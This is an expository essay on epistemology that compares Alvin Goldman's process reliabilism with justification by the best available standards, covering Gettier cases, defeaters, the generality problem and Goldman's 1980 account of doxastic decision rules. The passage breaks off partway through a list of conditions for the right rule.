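# Justification by process reliability versus justification by the best available standards

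## What it means to call a belief justified

In epistemology, the study of knowledge, a justified belief is one in good standing with respect to truth and knowledge. Philosophers roughly agree on that but disagree about what gives a belief this standing. Process reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when the type of process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) gave this view its classic form. On a rival view, a belief is justified when the believer followed the best available standards, meaning the best rules or methods of inquiry that a person could use or identify in that situation, whether or not they are reliable. The two views usually count the same beliefs as justified, because the best methods people have are usually fairly reliable. They differ when the best methods anyone has are bad, and when a process works well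 but nobody has a reason to trust it.

### Two believers

Suppose an eighteenth-century physician has mastered the best medical textbook of her day. She examines a feverish patient, checks his symptoms against the book, and comes to believe that the powder its authors recommend will cure him. The powder cures about two patients in ten. She doesn't suspect this because nobody has run a trial, some patients recover regardless of treatment, and the authors blame the failures on starting treatment too late.

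Another example is a man who buys horses at country fairs. After looking at a horse for a few seconds, he forms a belief about whether it will go lame within the year, and he is right nine times in ten. He cannot say what he notices. He has never kept a tally or thought to ask why he should trust the feeling.

Which of them believes with justification?

There is a good deal to say for the physician. She took care, she used the best source there was, and no colleague could have corrected her. That her belief is probably false does not settle the matter, since most philosophers now accept that a justified belief can be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of someone who understands Newton's physics, finds the arguments sound and hears every living physicist endorse them. It is plausible that this person's belief is justified, even though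 Einstein will later show that Newton was wrong. (The comparison flatters the physician a little. Newton's theory gives very nearly the right answer for most of what people used it for, and her powder mostly fails.)

On the other side, suppose her patient is one of the lucky two. Her belief that the powder would cure him is then true, but hardly anyone would say she knew it. The obvious explanation is that her method was no good, however conscientiously she applied it.

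The horse buyer is right, which matters if the point of forming beliefs is to have true ones. His situation is also common, since most people recognise a friend's face without being able to list the features that gave it away. Goldman did not assume that a person with a justified belief can state a justification for it. In his example, someone who once had compelling evidence for a belief but has forgotten it may be unable to defend the belief and still be justified in holding it. The example gives the buyer only limited support, because he never had any evidence.

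To the buyer, his feeling about the horse seems exactly like a hunch. People who act on hunches are the standard example of people without justification, and he could offer nothing to distinguish himself from them. He has kept no tally of his verdicts. If he had, and had found ninety of the last hundred correct, he would have an ordinary inductive reason to trust the next one, and both camps could call him justified. Goldman made a parallel point about an imaginary world in which wishful thinking usually comes true. The case is puzzling only if the inhabitants have not learned of this success and reasoned from it.

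### Truth, knowledge and luck

Part of the difficulty is that "justified" has several meanings in ordinary speech. The physician's belief in her powder might be called justified because it helps her sleep, or because she needs it to keep her post. Rebus Community's textbook chapter *Epistemic Justification* calls these psychological and prudential justification. It sets them aside because, unlike epistemic justification, which is the kind at issue here, they have nothing to do with getting at the truth.

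Even with that restriction, the word "justified" has more than one meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines epistemic justification as the right standing of a person's beliefs with respect to knowledge, but notes that philosophers disagree about what this means. For some it means that the belief is more likely to be true, for others that it is more likely to be knowledge, and for others that the person formed or holds it responsibly. William Alston complained in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification* that his colleagues had spent far more energy on the conditions under which beliefs are justified than on what it is for a belief to be justified at all. His complaint applies to the two cases because, if one philosopher uses the word for a link with truth and another for responsible conduct, they can disagree about the physician without contradicting each other.

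A person can have good grounds for a claim without believing it on those grounds. Suppose the physician had read the textbook but believed in the powder because of a dream. The book would still have given her whatever support it gives, but her belief would not rest on that support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* calls having such grounds propositional justification, and believing something on the basis of them doxastic justification. The dispute between reliability and best standards is mainly about doxastic justification, which concerns the beliefs people hold and how they came to hold them.

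Philosophers care about justification largely because of its supposed place in knowledge. True belief alone is not knowledge, since a person can guess correctly. On the traditional account, someone knows a proposition when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that these conditions are not enough. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket, so his belief is true and justified but is not knowledge.

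Most philosophers concluded that justification is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. This weakens the quick argument against the physician. She did not know that her patient would recover, but Smith did not know about the coins either, and Gettier took him to be clearly justified. Her defender can say that, like Smith, she reasoned carefully from a false claim she had good grounds for and reached a conclusion that was true by luck. Whether that defence works depends on whether a textbook with a record of two in ten can give anyone good grounds, which is the original question.

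### Reliability and the view from within

Reliability here means the proportion of the beliefs produced by a process that are true. The horse buyer's way of judging scores 0.9 and the physician's 0.2. Only a type of process can have such a score, because a single belief is simply true or false. Goldman thought the ordinary notion of justification was too vague to determine exactly how high the score must be, but he said it need not be perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) adds that the threshold must be above one half, and presumably well above it. On the simplest version of process reliabilism, then, the buyer's belief is justified and the physician's is not.

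How reliable a process is depends on how one describes it. "Believing what a respected textbook recommends" covers geometry and navigation as well as fevers, and may be fairly reliable, while "believing what this textbook recommends for fevers" is unreliable. The narrower description is the natural one for the physician, but the definition of reliability doesn't require it.

Many people object to the reliabilist verdict on the two cases because neither believer could have worked out his or her own score. This objection reflects a general division between internalists and externalists. Internalists tie justification to what the believer can tell by reflecting on reasons, experiences and memories. Externalists, including process reliabilists, let it depend on facts that the believer may be unable to tell. In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee prefer to state internalism as the claim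 that the justification of a person's beliefs cannot differ unless something in the person's mind differs. Suppose the physician has a twin in another world, alike in every thought and experience and with the same book on her shelf, but the powder works there. An internalist of Feldman and Conee's sort must give both women the same verdict. A reliabilist who scores each woman's process by its results in her own world will say that the twin's belief is justified and the physician's is not.

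The best-standards view differs from internalism because whether a physician's textbook was the best available depends on facts she may be wrong about: what other books existed, who had access to them and what her colleagues had found out. If she follows the best standards she has heard of while a better book sits unread in the next town, she can't settle by introspection whether that book counts as "available".

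The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* separates two debates between internalists and externalists, one about whether knowledge requires some internal condition and one about justification itself. One could therefore hold that the horse buyer knows the horse will go lame but has no justification for believing it. Some reliabilists take roughly this position. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they drop the word "justification" and describe knowledge directly as true belief with the right sort of link to the facts. They must then give up the traditional account, on which nobody knows anything without justification.

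This dispute rests on a disagreement about what the concept of justification is for. Descartes and the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford belong to a tradition that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the guidance model, on which justification helps people choose well what to believe. A physician, for example, can consult a book, but she can't consult the long-run success rate of her own methods if nobody has measured it. Other philosophers want an objective description of how ways of forming beliefs relate to the world, whether or not the believer could use it.

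Both sides need the idea of a defeater, something in the believer's situation that removes justification the belief would otherwise have. Goldman imagined a man called Jones whose parents invent a story that he had amnesia at the age of seven and that his apparent memories of that time are false. Jones has excellent reason to trust his parents, but he goes on believing the memories, which are genuine. Goldman judged that these beliefs are not justified, even though they are true and memory is a reliable process. A defeater can therefore be false and still remove justification, and Jones would have given up some true beliefs if he had responded properly to what he heard.

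Defeaters can also remove the physician's justification. If a colleague showed her a parish register in which patients who took the powder died more often than those who didn't, the best standards available to her would no longer include trusting the book on fevers. As in Jones's case, a respected farrier's warning that the buyer did no better than chance would remove any justification the buyer had, even if the farrier was mistaken.

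### Three questions

People who argue about such cases often run together three questions that need separate answers.

- Did a reliable process produce the belief?
- Did the believer use the best standards available?
- Can anyone fairly blame the believer?

The physician's case shows that a belief can meet the best available standards even when the process that produced it is unreliable. The buyer's case shows that someone can form a belief by a reliable process without following any standard he could state. Blamelessness is harder to separate from the use of good standards, because nobody blames the physician, and her justification may seem to consist only in that. Some philosophers define justification as blamelessness. *The Composite Nature of Epistemic Justification* lists that definition among several existing views and argues that each misses something intuitively compelling.

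Two more variations on the physician example show why the definition is doubtful. Suppose she is feverish herself, misreads a line and comes to believe that the patient needs ten times the usual dose. She has not followed any standards, let alone the best available, but it would be harsh to blame her. She has an excuse, which is a reason not to blame someone even though they have broken a norm. Now suppose she is well but bored, and tosses a coin to decide whether to consult the textbook or an almanac. She gets the textbook and applies it correctly. She has used the best standards of her day, but she deserves blame for choosing them by coin toss.

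In *The Internalist Conception of Justification* (1980), Goldman suspected that people do not have voluntary control over their beliefs, except perhaps within a restricted range. If he was right, blaming someone for a belief usually means blaming them for something related that they could control, such as skimping on reading or choosing to ignore a warning.

The question about best standards also has a weakness, because it is unclear which methods count as "available." The eighteenth century had the patients, notebooks and patience that a controlled trial needs, but that may not mean the method was available to the physician. Goldman asked whether scientific procedures were "available" to people who lived in pre-scientific ages, and gave no firm answer. If the word is read broadly, nearly everyone in history is at fault for ignoring better methods, while if it is read strictly, no one is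 at fault for ignoring a method that did not come to mind. Most people would want something in between, but it isn't obvious what.

### Alvin Goldman

Goldman (1938–2024), who did most to shape this debate, worked on both accounts of justification. He took his doctorate at Princeton in 1965, taught at Michigan, Illinois at Chicago and Arizona, and retired from Rutgers in 2018. Throughout his career he drew on cognitive science to try to explain how knowledge and justification fit into the natural world. According to Rutgers University's obituary, *Alvin Goldman*, a 2016 poll of about 400 of his peers ranked him second among English-language epistemologists since 1945, behind W. V. O. Quine.

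Alvin Goldman developed the argument in four works. "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979) set out process reliabilism as a theory of justification. Michael Williams later called this turn in the field "the Reliabilist Revolution", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. "The Internalist Conception of Justification" (1980) discussed the rules a person might use to decide what to believe. The book *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986) restated the reliability theory in terms of rules. "Strong and Weak Justification" (1988) distinguished two conceptions of justification. In the lecture notes "Reliabilism", Mattey presents that paper as an attempt to accommodate both internalists and externalists.

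## Reliable processes as the source of justification (1979)

Goldman wrote "What Is Justified Belief?" to explain why people ordinarily count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified, not to propose better standards or rules for believers to follow. Taking normative ethics as his model, he wanted a test for justified belief that a person could understand without already knowing which beliefs are justified. Act-utilitarianism offers such a test for actions, since it holds that an action is right if and only if it produces at least as much net happiness as any alternative open to the agent.

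He therefore kept epistemic terms such as "knows", "sees that" and "has good grounds" out of the foundations of the theory, because applying them already requires the sort of judgement the theory was meant to explain. He allowed "believes", "true", "causes" and "implies", as well as "probable" when it refers to a frequency. The word "justified" could appear only in later clauses that lead back to the foundations, much as one can define a person's ancestors as their parents and the parents of their ancestors.

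Goldman also wanted the conditions for justification to be deep enough to explain something, as well as correct. For example, it may be true that anyone who has a sensation of red, and believes he has one, is justified in that belief, but this principle does not explain what is special about sensations.

### Four traditional candidates

Earlier philosophers had looked for beliefs with some special security and tried to rest justification on those. Goldman examined four versions of the idea.

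One proposed principle is that a belief is justified if it is indubitable. If that means the believer has no grounds for doubt, the principle is inadmissible because "grounds" is an epistemic term. If it means the believer is psychologically unable to doubt, the principle is admissible but false. A religious fanatic may be unable to doubt his creed without being justified in believing it. Similarly, during Watergate, the scandal that ended Richard Nixon's presidency, someone could have been so dazzled by the office of president that no evidence shook his trust in Nixon's word.

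Self-evidence has a similar difficulty, since "evident" is often another word for "justified". Goldman tried reading "self-evident" as "impossible to understand without believing". If this means impossible for human beings, then any belief that people are born unable to resist would count as justified, which seems wrong. If it means logically impossible, he suspected that nothing qualifies, because one can imagine a creature that understands even a simple logical truth without believing it.

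Roderick Chisholm, a leading internalist, had given a special role to "self-presenting" propositions such as "I am thinking". On one reading, the truth of such a proposition guarantees that the person believes it. Goldman imagined a law of nature by which anyone in a certain brain state, B, believes that he is in B. A surgeon happens to induce B in a patient, who suddenly believes that he is in B. Nobody would call this belief justified, even though the law guarantees that the patient holds it.

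A guarantee in the other direction, from belief to truth, doesn't make a belief justified either. Philosophers call a proposition incorrigible when nobody can believe it falsely. Every mathematical truth is incorrigible in this sense, even one that somebody believes through hopelessly confused reasoning. Goldman's nonmathematical example is Humperdink, who studies logic with Elmer Fraud, a teacher he has no reason to trust. Fraud teaches that any "either-or" statement with at least forty parts is very probably true. Humperdink meets one whose seventh part is "I exist". He believes the statement because of Fraud's rule, without noticing that this part makes the whole statement true, so his belief is unjustified even though it cannot be false.

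Goldman argued that these principles fail because they don't restrict why a person holds a belief. In each counterexample, the belief meets the stated condition but has a bad cause, such as a surgeon's intervention, a bogus rule, or the aura of the Presidency. He concluded that a correct theory must refer to causes, including whatever sustains a belief after it forms. This applies to inference too, since a person may justifiably believe one thing that entails another, yet believe the second out of wishful thinking.

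Goldman compared the causes of belief that confer justification with those that don't. Confused reasoning, wishful thinking, emotional attachment, guesswork and hasty generalisation plainly don't, and they all tend to produce error. The processes that confer justification, such as perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection, usually produce true beliefs. Degrees of justification also vary with reliability. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from thirty yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it far off, and beliefs formed in the better conditions are more often true.

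The argument that justification depends on a belief's cause is stronger than the argument that the cause must be a reliable process. An internalist can agree that a justified belief must have the right cause and hold that the right cause is the believer's evidence. Goldman's two lists fit both views, since wishful thinkers and guessers neglect evidence as well as get things wrong. A test between the views requires a process that is reliable without evidence, or evidence that reliably misleads.

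### Two clauses and a history

In 1979, Goldman defined a process as a way of turning inputs into beliefs. With some hesitation, he limited processes to those inside the believer's nervous system. Some processes, such as seeing, need no beliefs as input. Others, such as inference and memory, work on beliefs the person already has, so it would be unfair to judge them simply by how often their results are true.

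Goldman called a process conditionally reliable when a sufficient proportion of its outputs are true given that its inputs are true. For example, if a bookkeeper adds up columns correctly 99 times in 100, her adding has a conditional reliability of 0.99. This remains so even if half of the ledgers she receives contain a false entry, which would make about half of her totals wrong through no fault in her adding.

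With that notion in hand he stated the theory in two clauses:

- A belief is justified if it results immediately from a reliable process that takes no beliefs as input.
- A belief is justified if it results immediately from a conditionally reliable process that takes beliefs as input, and those input beliefs are themselves justified.

Goldman added a closing clause that no other beliefs are justified. The theory is historical because whether a belief is justified depends on every step in how it was formed. Goldman contrasted it with "current time-slice" theories, on which only the believer's situation at the moment matters. Two people with the same thoughts today could differ in whether their beliefs are justified, because one formed a crucial premise years ago by careful observation and the other by wishful thinking.

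Under these clauses, the eighteenth-century physician's problem is her premise that this powder cures such fevers. Her eyesight is reliable, and her reasoning from that premise to "it will cure this patient" is conditionally reliable. But if she got the premise by an unreliable process, it is unjustified, and so is everything she infers from it.

Goldman felt some pull towards a kinder verdict. He described a person who reasons impeccably from some unjustified beliefs. The conclusion can seem justified, because the person did as well as anyone could expect from that starting point. Goldman named this idea Terminal-Phase Reliabilism and set it aside, because knowledge requires a sound history and not only a sound last step. Under Terminal-Phase Reliabilism, the physician would get some credit, but not for using the best book of her day, since she would get just as much if she had learned of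 the powder in a dream.

### When small errors add up

An awkward consequence of the second clause is that it can make a belief justified even when the belief is more likely than not to rest on a mistake. Suppose someone starts from a justified true belief and makes a series of inferences, each 90% reliable. The inferences fail independently of one another, and any failure spoils the final result. The chance that all of them succeed is about 0.59 (0.9^5) after five inferences and about 0.48 after seven. Yet if 90% is reliable enough, the clause makes every conclusion justified, including the seventh, because each comes by a reliable process from a justified belief.

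Goldman raised this kind of objection himself in his tenth note. He replied that he meant to capture the ordinary notion of justification. People had formed that notion without noticing the problem, he argued, so a correct account of it could have the same defect. Anyone who wanted more than the ordinary notion might strengthen the clauses.

That reply is consistent, but it weakens the connection between justification and truth that made reliabilism attractive. After a handful of steps, a belief can be justified without being likely to be true. An obvious repair is to require the whole chain to be reliable enough. People would then lack justification for the conclusions of many long arguments in which every step looks good, which may be the right result.

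Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, questioned whether a high proportion of truths is the right measure. In his example, a factory knows that exactly one in every thousand of its widgets is defective. One inspector plays a video game and stamps every widget "OK", and he is right 999 times in 1,000. His colleague tests each widget carefully with a detector and is right about 997 times in 1,000. Adler argued that she can know that a particular widget is sound and he cannot, although his method is right more often. The first inspector would also have stamped the defective widget "OK", but defects are so rare that this barely lowers his score. A reliabilist could count mistakes about good and bad widgets separately, but that changes the measure, and they would have to explain why the change matters to justification.

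### Wishes that come true

Goldman imagined a world where a benevolent demon arranges the facts so that wishful thinking usually comes true. Wishful thinking is a reliable process in that world. Goldman admitted that it was unclear, both to him and to people he had asked, whether the beliefs it produces are intuitively justified.

He could simply accept that they are. For readers who found this intolerable he offered two ways out. The theory might count only how a process performs in a natural environment, where nobody is arranging the facts to suit or thwart believers. Or it might judge processes by their reliability in our world, wherever the believer lives. Since wishful thinking does badly here, it would confer no justification there. (A mirror image of the case, in which a demon deceives careful believers, later became one of the main objections to reliabilism.)

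Goldman credited Mark Kaplan with pointing out a flaw in the appeal to our world. Suppose the demon is in our world, has done nothing until now, and is about to start granting wishes. Wishful thinking will then be reliable here too in the long run, so people who indulge in it today will count as justified, which still seems wrong.

Goldman responded by returning to his original aim, which was to explain why we count certain beliefs as justified. Such an explanation must refer to what we believe about reliability rather than to the facts about it. We don't count beliefs formed by wishful thinking as justified because we regard wishful thinking as unreliable, and this explanation of our practice is correct even if we are mistaken about wishful thinking.

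This concession is larger than it may appear, because a theory on which reliability makes beliefs justified differs from a theory on which people call beliefs justified when they think the process reliable. The eighteenth-century physician's colleagues would have called her justified because they trusted the textbook, but a modern reader who knows about the two cures in ten would not. If the account describes only how people use the word, both are using it in the usual way, and the account does not settle who is right. Goldman said he was not sure how to put the point in the standard form of a philosophical analysis, and he then went back to that form.

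### Jones and what he could have done

The two clauses also give the wrong result for Jones, who trusts his genuine memories of being seven despite his parents' credible story that he had amnesia. Because memory is reliable, the clauses imply that his beliefs are justified, so Goldman had to change the theory.

Goldman considered several repairs before settling on one. The theory could require Jones to be justified in believing that his memories come from a reliable process, but then it would explain justification in terms of justification. It could require only that he believe this, but Jones still does, so the requirement would not rule out his memory beliefs. It could also require that this further belief come from a reliable process. Goldman objected that animals and young children have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from, yet surely some of their beliefs are justified.

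Jones neglects strong evidence against his memories. If he used it properly, he would give them up. Proper use of evidence is itself a conditionally reliable process, so Goldman added a condition that a belief is justified only if the believer had no other reliable or conditionally reliable process available that, had he used it as well, would have led him not to hold the belief. Justification now depends on the processes a person could and should have used, as well as on those he did use. Jones had no way of knowing that the extra process would make him give up true beliefs.

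This condition gives something like the best available standards a limited role in the reliability theory. A belief can lose its justification if the believer fails to use a good available process, but using the best available process doesn't justify a belief when that process is unreliable. So the physician may have neglected nothing within her reach and still be unjustified.

The condition also depends on the word "available", and it was here that Goldman raised his unanswered question about scientific procedures in pre-scientific ages. He did narrow the range of processes that count. It would be implausible to require every available process, since a belief can be justified even when gathering more evidence would have changed the believer's mind. What he had in mind was recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies. On that reading the physician need not run a trial.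 If she had already read a parish register full of dead patients and never thought about it, however, the condition would count against her. He left the boundary vague and defended this by saying that the ordinary notion is vague too. (He took up availability again in 1988.)

Beddor (2015), in *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat*, called the condition the Alternative Reliable Process Account and argued by counterexample that it fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection from Beddor and from Jack Lyons, that the condition deals poorly with cases in which one defeater removes another. Suppose Jones later finds a letter in which his parents admit the hoax. He should then be justified in trusting his memories again. But he could still use the process of believing what his parents told him, and if he did so without taking the letter into account, he would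 stop trusting those memories. Goldman's wording would need to exclude that process.

One alternative is to redescribe the process that produces Jones's beliefs. After the conversation, they come from memory combined with ignoring testimony that his memory is faulty, rather than from memory alone, and that combination may be unreliable. This avoids appealing to what he might have done, but it works only if there is a principled reason to describe the process that way.

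### Advice to the undecided

The word "available" appears again when Goldman explains a second use of "justified". Someone who hasn't decided whether it will rain may ask whether she would be justified in believing that it will. She has no belief yet, so there is no process to assess. Goldman called this kind of justification ex ante, and the justification of a belief someone already holds ex post. These terms correspond closely to propositional and doxastic justification, respectively.

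Goldman defined ex ante justification in terms of ex post justification. A person is justified ex ante in believing something if she has available a reliable operation that, applied to her present state of mind, would more or less immediately produce that belief, and the belief would be justified ex post. This reversed the usual order of explanation. According to Neta, in *Two Legacies of Goldman's Epistemology*, most philosophers had hoped to work out by pure reflection what evidence supports what, and then explain a justified belief as one properly based on good evidence. If Goldman was right, philosophers should begin with how people actually form beliefs, which is partly a matter for psychology.

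Neta illustrates the advantage with a case from John Turri. Two men know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. Both conclude from these two premises alone that the Spurs will win. One uses the ordinary rule of inference. The other follows a rule that lets him infer anything from any two premises. Both base the same conclusion on the same good evidence, but only the first man's belief is justified. Goldman's theory explains why, since the second man's rule would produce mostly false beliefs.

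The definition of ex ante justification is less secure. Neta discusses a person who has strong evidence that it will rain and strong evidence that he doesn't believe it will. His evidence supports "it will rain and I do not believe that it will", but believing this would be irrational because the belief would defeat itself. So a proposition can be well supported by a person's evidence and still be unsuitable for him to believe, and an account of ex ante justification has to specify whether it is about evidential support or suitability for belief. Frise argues in *Upping the Ex Ante Problem for Reliabilism* that the main reliabilist account of ex ante justification fails, which would leave reliabilists with a theory of when the beliefs people hold are justified, but no theory of what people would be justified in believing.

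### The generality problem

The physician's use of her textbook, like any process that produces a belief, fits many descriptions, each with its own reliability. Goldman saw the danger in 1979, because a process described so narrowly that it happens only once is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable, depending on whether the one belief it produces is true.

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, turned this worry into a general objection to the theory. In their main example, a woman who knows trees well looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple nearby. The process that produced her belief belongs to countless types, including vision, perception, identifying a tree, judging by leaf shape and processes that occur indoors. Reliabilists have to specify which of these types must be reliable for her belief to be justified.

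Invented figures show how much depends on the choice. Suppose she looks out again at dusk, correctly judges another tree to be a maple, and has the following record.

| Type of process | Beliefs formed | True | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a belief by sight | 10,000 | 9,700 | 97% |
| Identifying a tree by sight | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Identifying a tree by sight at dusk | 100 | 45 | 45% |
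| Identifying a maple by leaf shape at dusk | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Identifying this tree on this evening | 1 | 1 | 100% |

If justification requires 90% reliability, her belief is justified on the first description, unjustified on the next two and justified on the last two, even though she and the tree are the same in all five.

Goldman suggested that the relevant processes might have to be neutral about content, so that they can take beliefs on any subject as input. He wanted to exclude the process of believing whatever the Pope asserts, which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible but still wouldn't seem to justify anyone. Under this restriction, the physician's process could not be "believing what this textbook recommends for fevers", because that is not neutral about content. It might be "believing what respected authorities assert", at least if one allows any authority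 on any subject, and that process may be fairly reliable. The physician's belief, the standard example of an unreliably formed belief, might then turn out to be justified.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution to the generality problem. It must select types by a general principle, not pick a convenient one for each case. The reliability of those types must plausibly match how justified the beliefs are. And the solution must remain a form of reliabilism. A theory that recognised just two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", would probably get good results, but it would fail the third condition because justification would then depend entirely on evidence.

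They then argued that no available source of types meets these conditions, and judged the prospects for a solution to be "worse than bleak". Everyday categories are too broad, since a quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden but not a belief about the exact number of its leaves. Scientific categories are too numerous, since one event can be an electrochemical process, a visual process and an act of recognition. The narrowest psychological description picks out a single type but gives the wrong result. If a type includes only processes with the same causes and the same resulting belief, then every belief in a necessary truth comes from a perfectly reliable type, however foolish the reasoning. The speaker's context doesn't help much either, because a person who says "she knows that's a maple" usually has no type of process in mind.

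Reliabilists have not accepted this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies, and Lyons's 2019 reply is the most developed of those that draw on psychology. He identifies the process type with the complete set of information-processing procedures that contributed to the belief, together with the values of any psychological variables that affect them in a lawlike way, such as how the person's attention was distributed. The colour of her socks does not count because it has no effect on the processing. This seems to deal with one of Conee and Feldman's sharper examples, in which a man identifies an elm by counting the notches on a leaf, dividing by six and getting his magic number, nine. An expert who recognises the same leaf uses a different procedure, so the two procedures may differ in reliability. However, the types become very narrow, and a person would need a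 detailed psychology of vision to learn how reliable one of them is.

Other philosophers reply that reliabilism's rivals also face the generality problem. Juan Comesaña pointed out that evidentialists, who explain justification by the support of evidence, also need an account of what it is to base a belief on evidence. He argued that any such account meets the same problem, and that reliabilists can use whatever solves it. *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* argues that his proposal fails and that evidentialists face no parallel problem. Michael Bishop argued that every theory needs a solution, because people can justify a belief by reflecting that they reached it through reliable reasoning. Conee, in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replied that Bishop's examples create no such difficulty for some theories. Even if Comesaña or Bishop is right, the problem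 remains unsolved, and their arguments show at most that reliabilism is no worse off than its rivals.

Goldman later gave a more relaxed reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Geraldine sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots using roughly the same technique. Her friend Henry can see that her way of shooting is reliable without being able to describe it in detail, and Goldman thought that people can judge belief-forming processes in the same way. The comparison is persuasive for someone with a long record of similar attempts, but less so for a single judgement, because it is hard to say what would count as doing the same thing again.

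Another approach is to study how ordinary people sort these processes. In *The Generality Problem Naturalized* (2011), Olsson argued that one major issue, how often people agree in their assessments of reliability, is empirical. He later drew on Eleanor Rosch's research on naming, which found that people shown an object overwhelmingly prefer a middle-level word such as "dog" to "animal" or "labrador". In one of her studies, at least 530 of 540 answers used the same middle-level word. Martin Jönsson then tested the idea on beliefs by showing people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asking how each character had done so. The participants tended to choose the same verbs, and their estimates of the processes' reliability correlated with their judgements of whether the beliefs were justified.

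These results help Goldman explain how people apply the word "justified". They do not establish a full theory of justification, because agreement about a process type does not show that the type's reliability makes the belief justified. Conee and Feldman's objection to everyday categories still applies, since people would presumably say that someone who sees a tree and someone who guesses the number of its leaves at a glance both formed their beliefs "by looking".

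Baker-Hytch, in *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, thinks that no solution to the generality problem can succeed. He argues that when someone weighs many pieces of evidence and settles on the best overall explanation, no type of process gives an intuitively correct verdict. Many important beliefs seem to be formed this way. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still lists the problem among the main challenges to reliabilism, but is cautiously optimistic about versions that also give evidence a role.

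Even after choosing a type of process, we would still have to choose the period over which to measure its reliability. Frise points out that forming a belief from a weather forecast is more reliable now than it was twenty years ago, because forecasting has improved. Medicine has improved much more since the eighteenth century. "Trusting the best medical textbook of one's day" would have low reliability if measured over the physician's lifetime and much higher reliability if measured up to the present, though none of the later textbooks could have helped her patient.

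## Rules a believer can follow and rules that are in fact best (1980)

Goldman did not mean process reliabilism as advice for someone deciding what to believe. In "The Internalist Conception of Justification", he asked what a theory that did give such advice would look like, and what would make the advice correct. He answered that the correct advice is whatever would in fact lead people to truth and away from error, even if they cannot tell that it would. In most of the paper, he argues against the alternative view that people must be able to establish for themselves that the advice is correct.

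### Evaluating and guiding

The philosopher Holly Goldman had pointed out that people can use a moral principle either to evaluate actions or to decide how to act. Act-utilitarianism is suitable for evaluating actions, whether or not it is correct. It is a poor guide to deciding, because people seldom know at the time which act will produce the most happiness. A utilitarian therefore needs another principle for making decisions. She could, for example, choose the act most likely to produce the most happiness, or the act with the greatest expected happiness, which is the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. These principles can conflict. Suppose one drug has a 60% chance of adding 10 units of happiness and a 40% chance of destroying 100, while another is certain to add 8. The risky drug is more likely to turn out best, but its expected value is −34 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4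 × 100).

Goldman drew the same distinction for justification. His 1979 theory evaluates beliefs by their causes, and a person may be unable to tell what is causing a belief or whether such causes are reliable. He suspected that many epistemologists had confused two projects, explaining the kind of justification that knowledge requires and finding rules for deciding what to believe. Descartes's policy of accepting only what he perceived clearly and distinctly belongs to the second project, as does Bayesianism, which holds that a person's degrees of confidence should obey the laws of probability. If the projects are separate, the eighteenth-century physician might follow good advice and still lack the justification needed for knowledge.

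### A rule as a function

Goldman called a rule for deciding what to believe a doxastic decision principle ("doxastic" means "having to do with belief"). It is a function from facts about a person's present condition, such as what she believes, seems to see and seems to remember, to an attitude to a proposition. The attitude may be to believe the proposition, suspend judgement, or hold it with some particular degree of confidence. He had in mind a complete set of instructions covering perception, memory and induction together. If R is the right rule and c is a person's condition at a certain time, then she is justified in believing p at that time if and only if R(c, p) = believe.

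Some functions, such as "If p is true, believe p", are useless as guides. This one would never lead anyone into error, but nobody can apply it to a proposition she is unsure about. Goldman therefore required that a person be able to tell whether an input condition holds, meaning that if she asked herself whether it held, she would believe that it did if and only if it did.

This requirement excludes many possible inputs. People misremember their past states of mind, so the history of a belief, which was decisive in 1979, can't be an input. Nor can the fact that one proposition implies another, since people often miss implications. Goldman admitted that people may not be able to tell what all their stored beliefs are. Timothy Williamson has since argued that people in any interesting condition, including a state of their own mind, can't always tell that they are in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia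 of Philosophy gives the example of a rule against turning up a radio that is already too loud. Someone may know the rule without being sure whether the radio is too loud. If Williamson is right, guidance is probably a matter of degree, and no rule fully meets Goldman's requirement.

### Weighing truth against error

The right function depends on what beliefs are for. Goldman assumed that people want as much true belief and as little false belief as possible. These aims compete, because a cautious rule prevents errors but also excludes some true beliefs. He left open how to weigh them because his argument did not depend on it, but a small example shows how much the weighting matters.

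In this example, a believer gains one point for each true belief, loses w points for each false one, and gets nothing for suspending judgement. Three rules, each applied to the same 100 yes-or-no questions, might score as follows.

| Rule | True beliefs | False beliefs | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 2 | Score if w = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venturesome | 70 | 20 | 50 | 30 | −530 |
| Cautious | 48 | 2 | 46 | 44 | −12 |
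| Never believe anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A different rule is best for each weight. The scoring also determines how confident a person should be before she believes something. If she thinks p has probability x, the expected score for believing it is x − w(1 − x), which is above zero only when x is greater than w/(1 + w). That threshold is one half when w is 1, two thirds when w is 2, and about 0.97 when w is 30.

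So even an omniscient observer could not name the best rule until someone had chosen w, and facts about reliability do not determine that choice. Goldman acknowledged that his externalism needs this choice but did not make it.

### Six conditions for the right rule

Goldman considered a series of conditions, each meant to specify when a rule is right. He used "optimal" to mean best at producing true belief and avoiding error.

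1. The rule is actually optimal.
2. We are justified in believing that it is optimal.
3. We believe that it is optimal.
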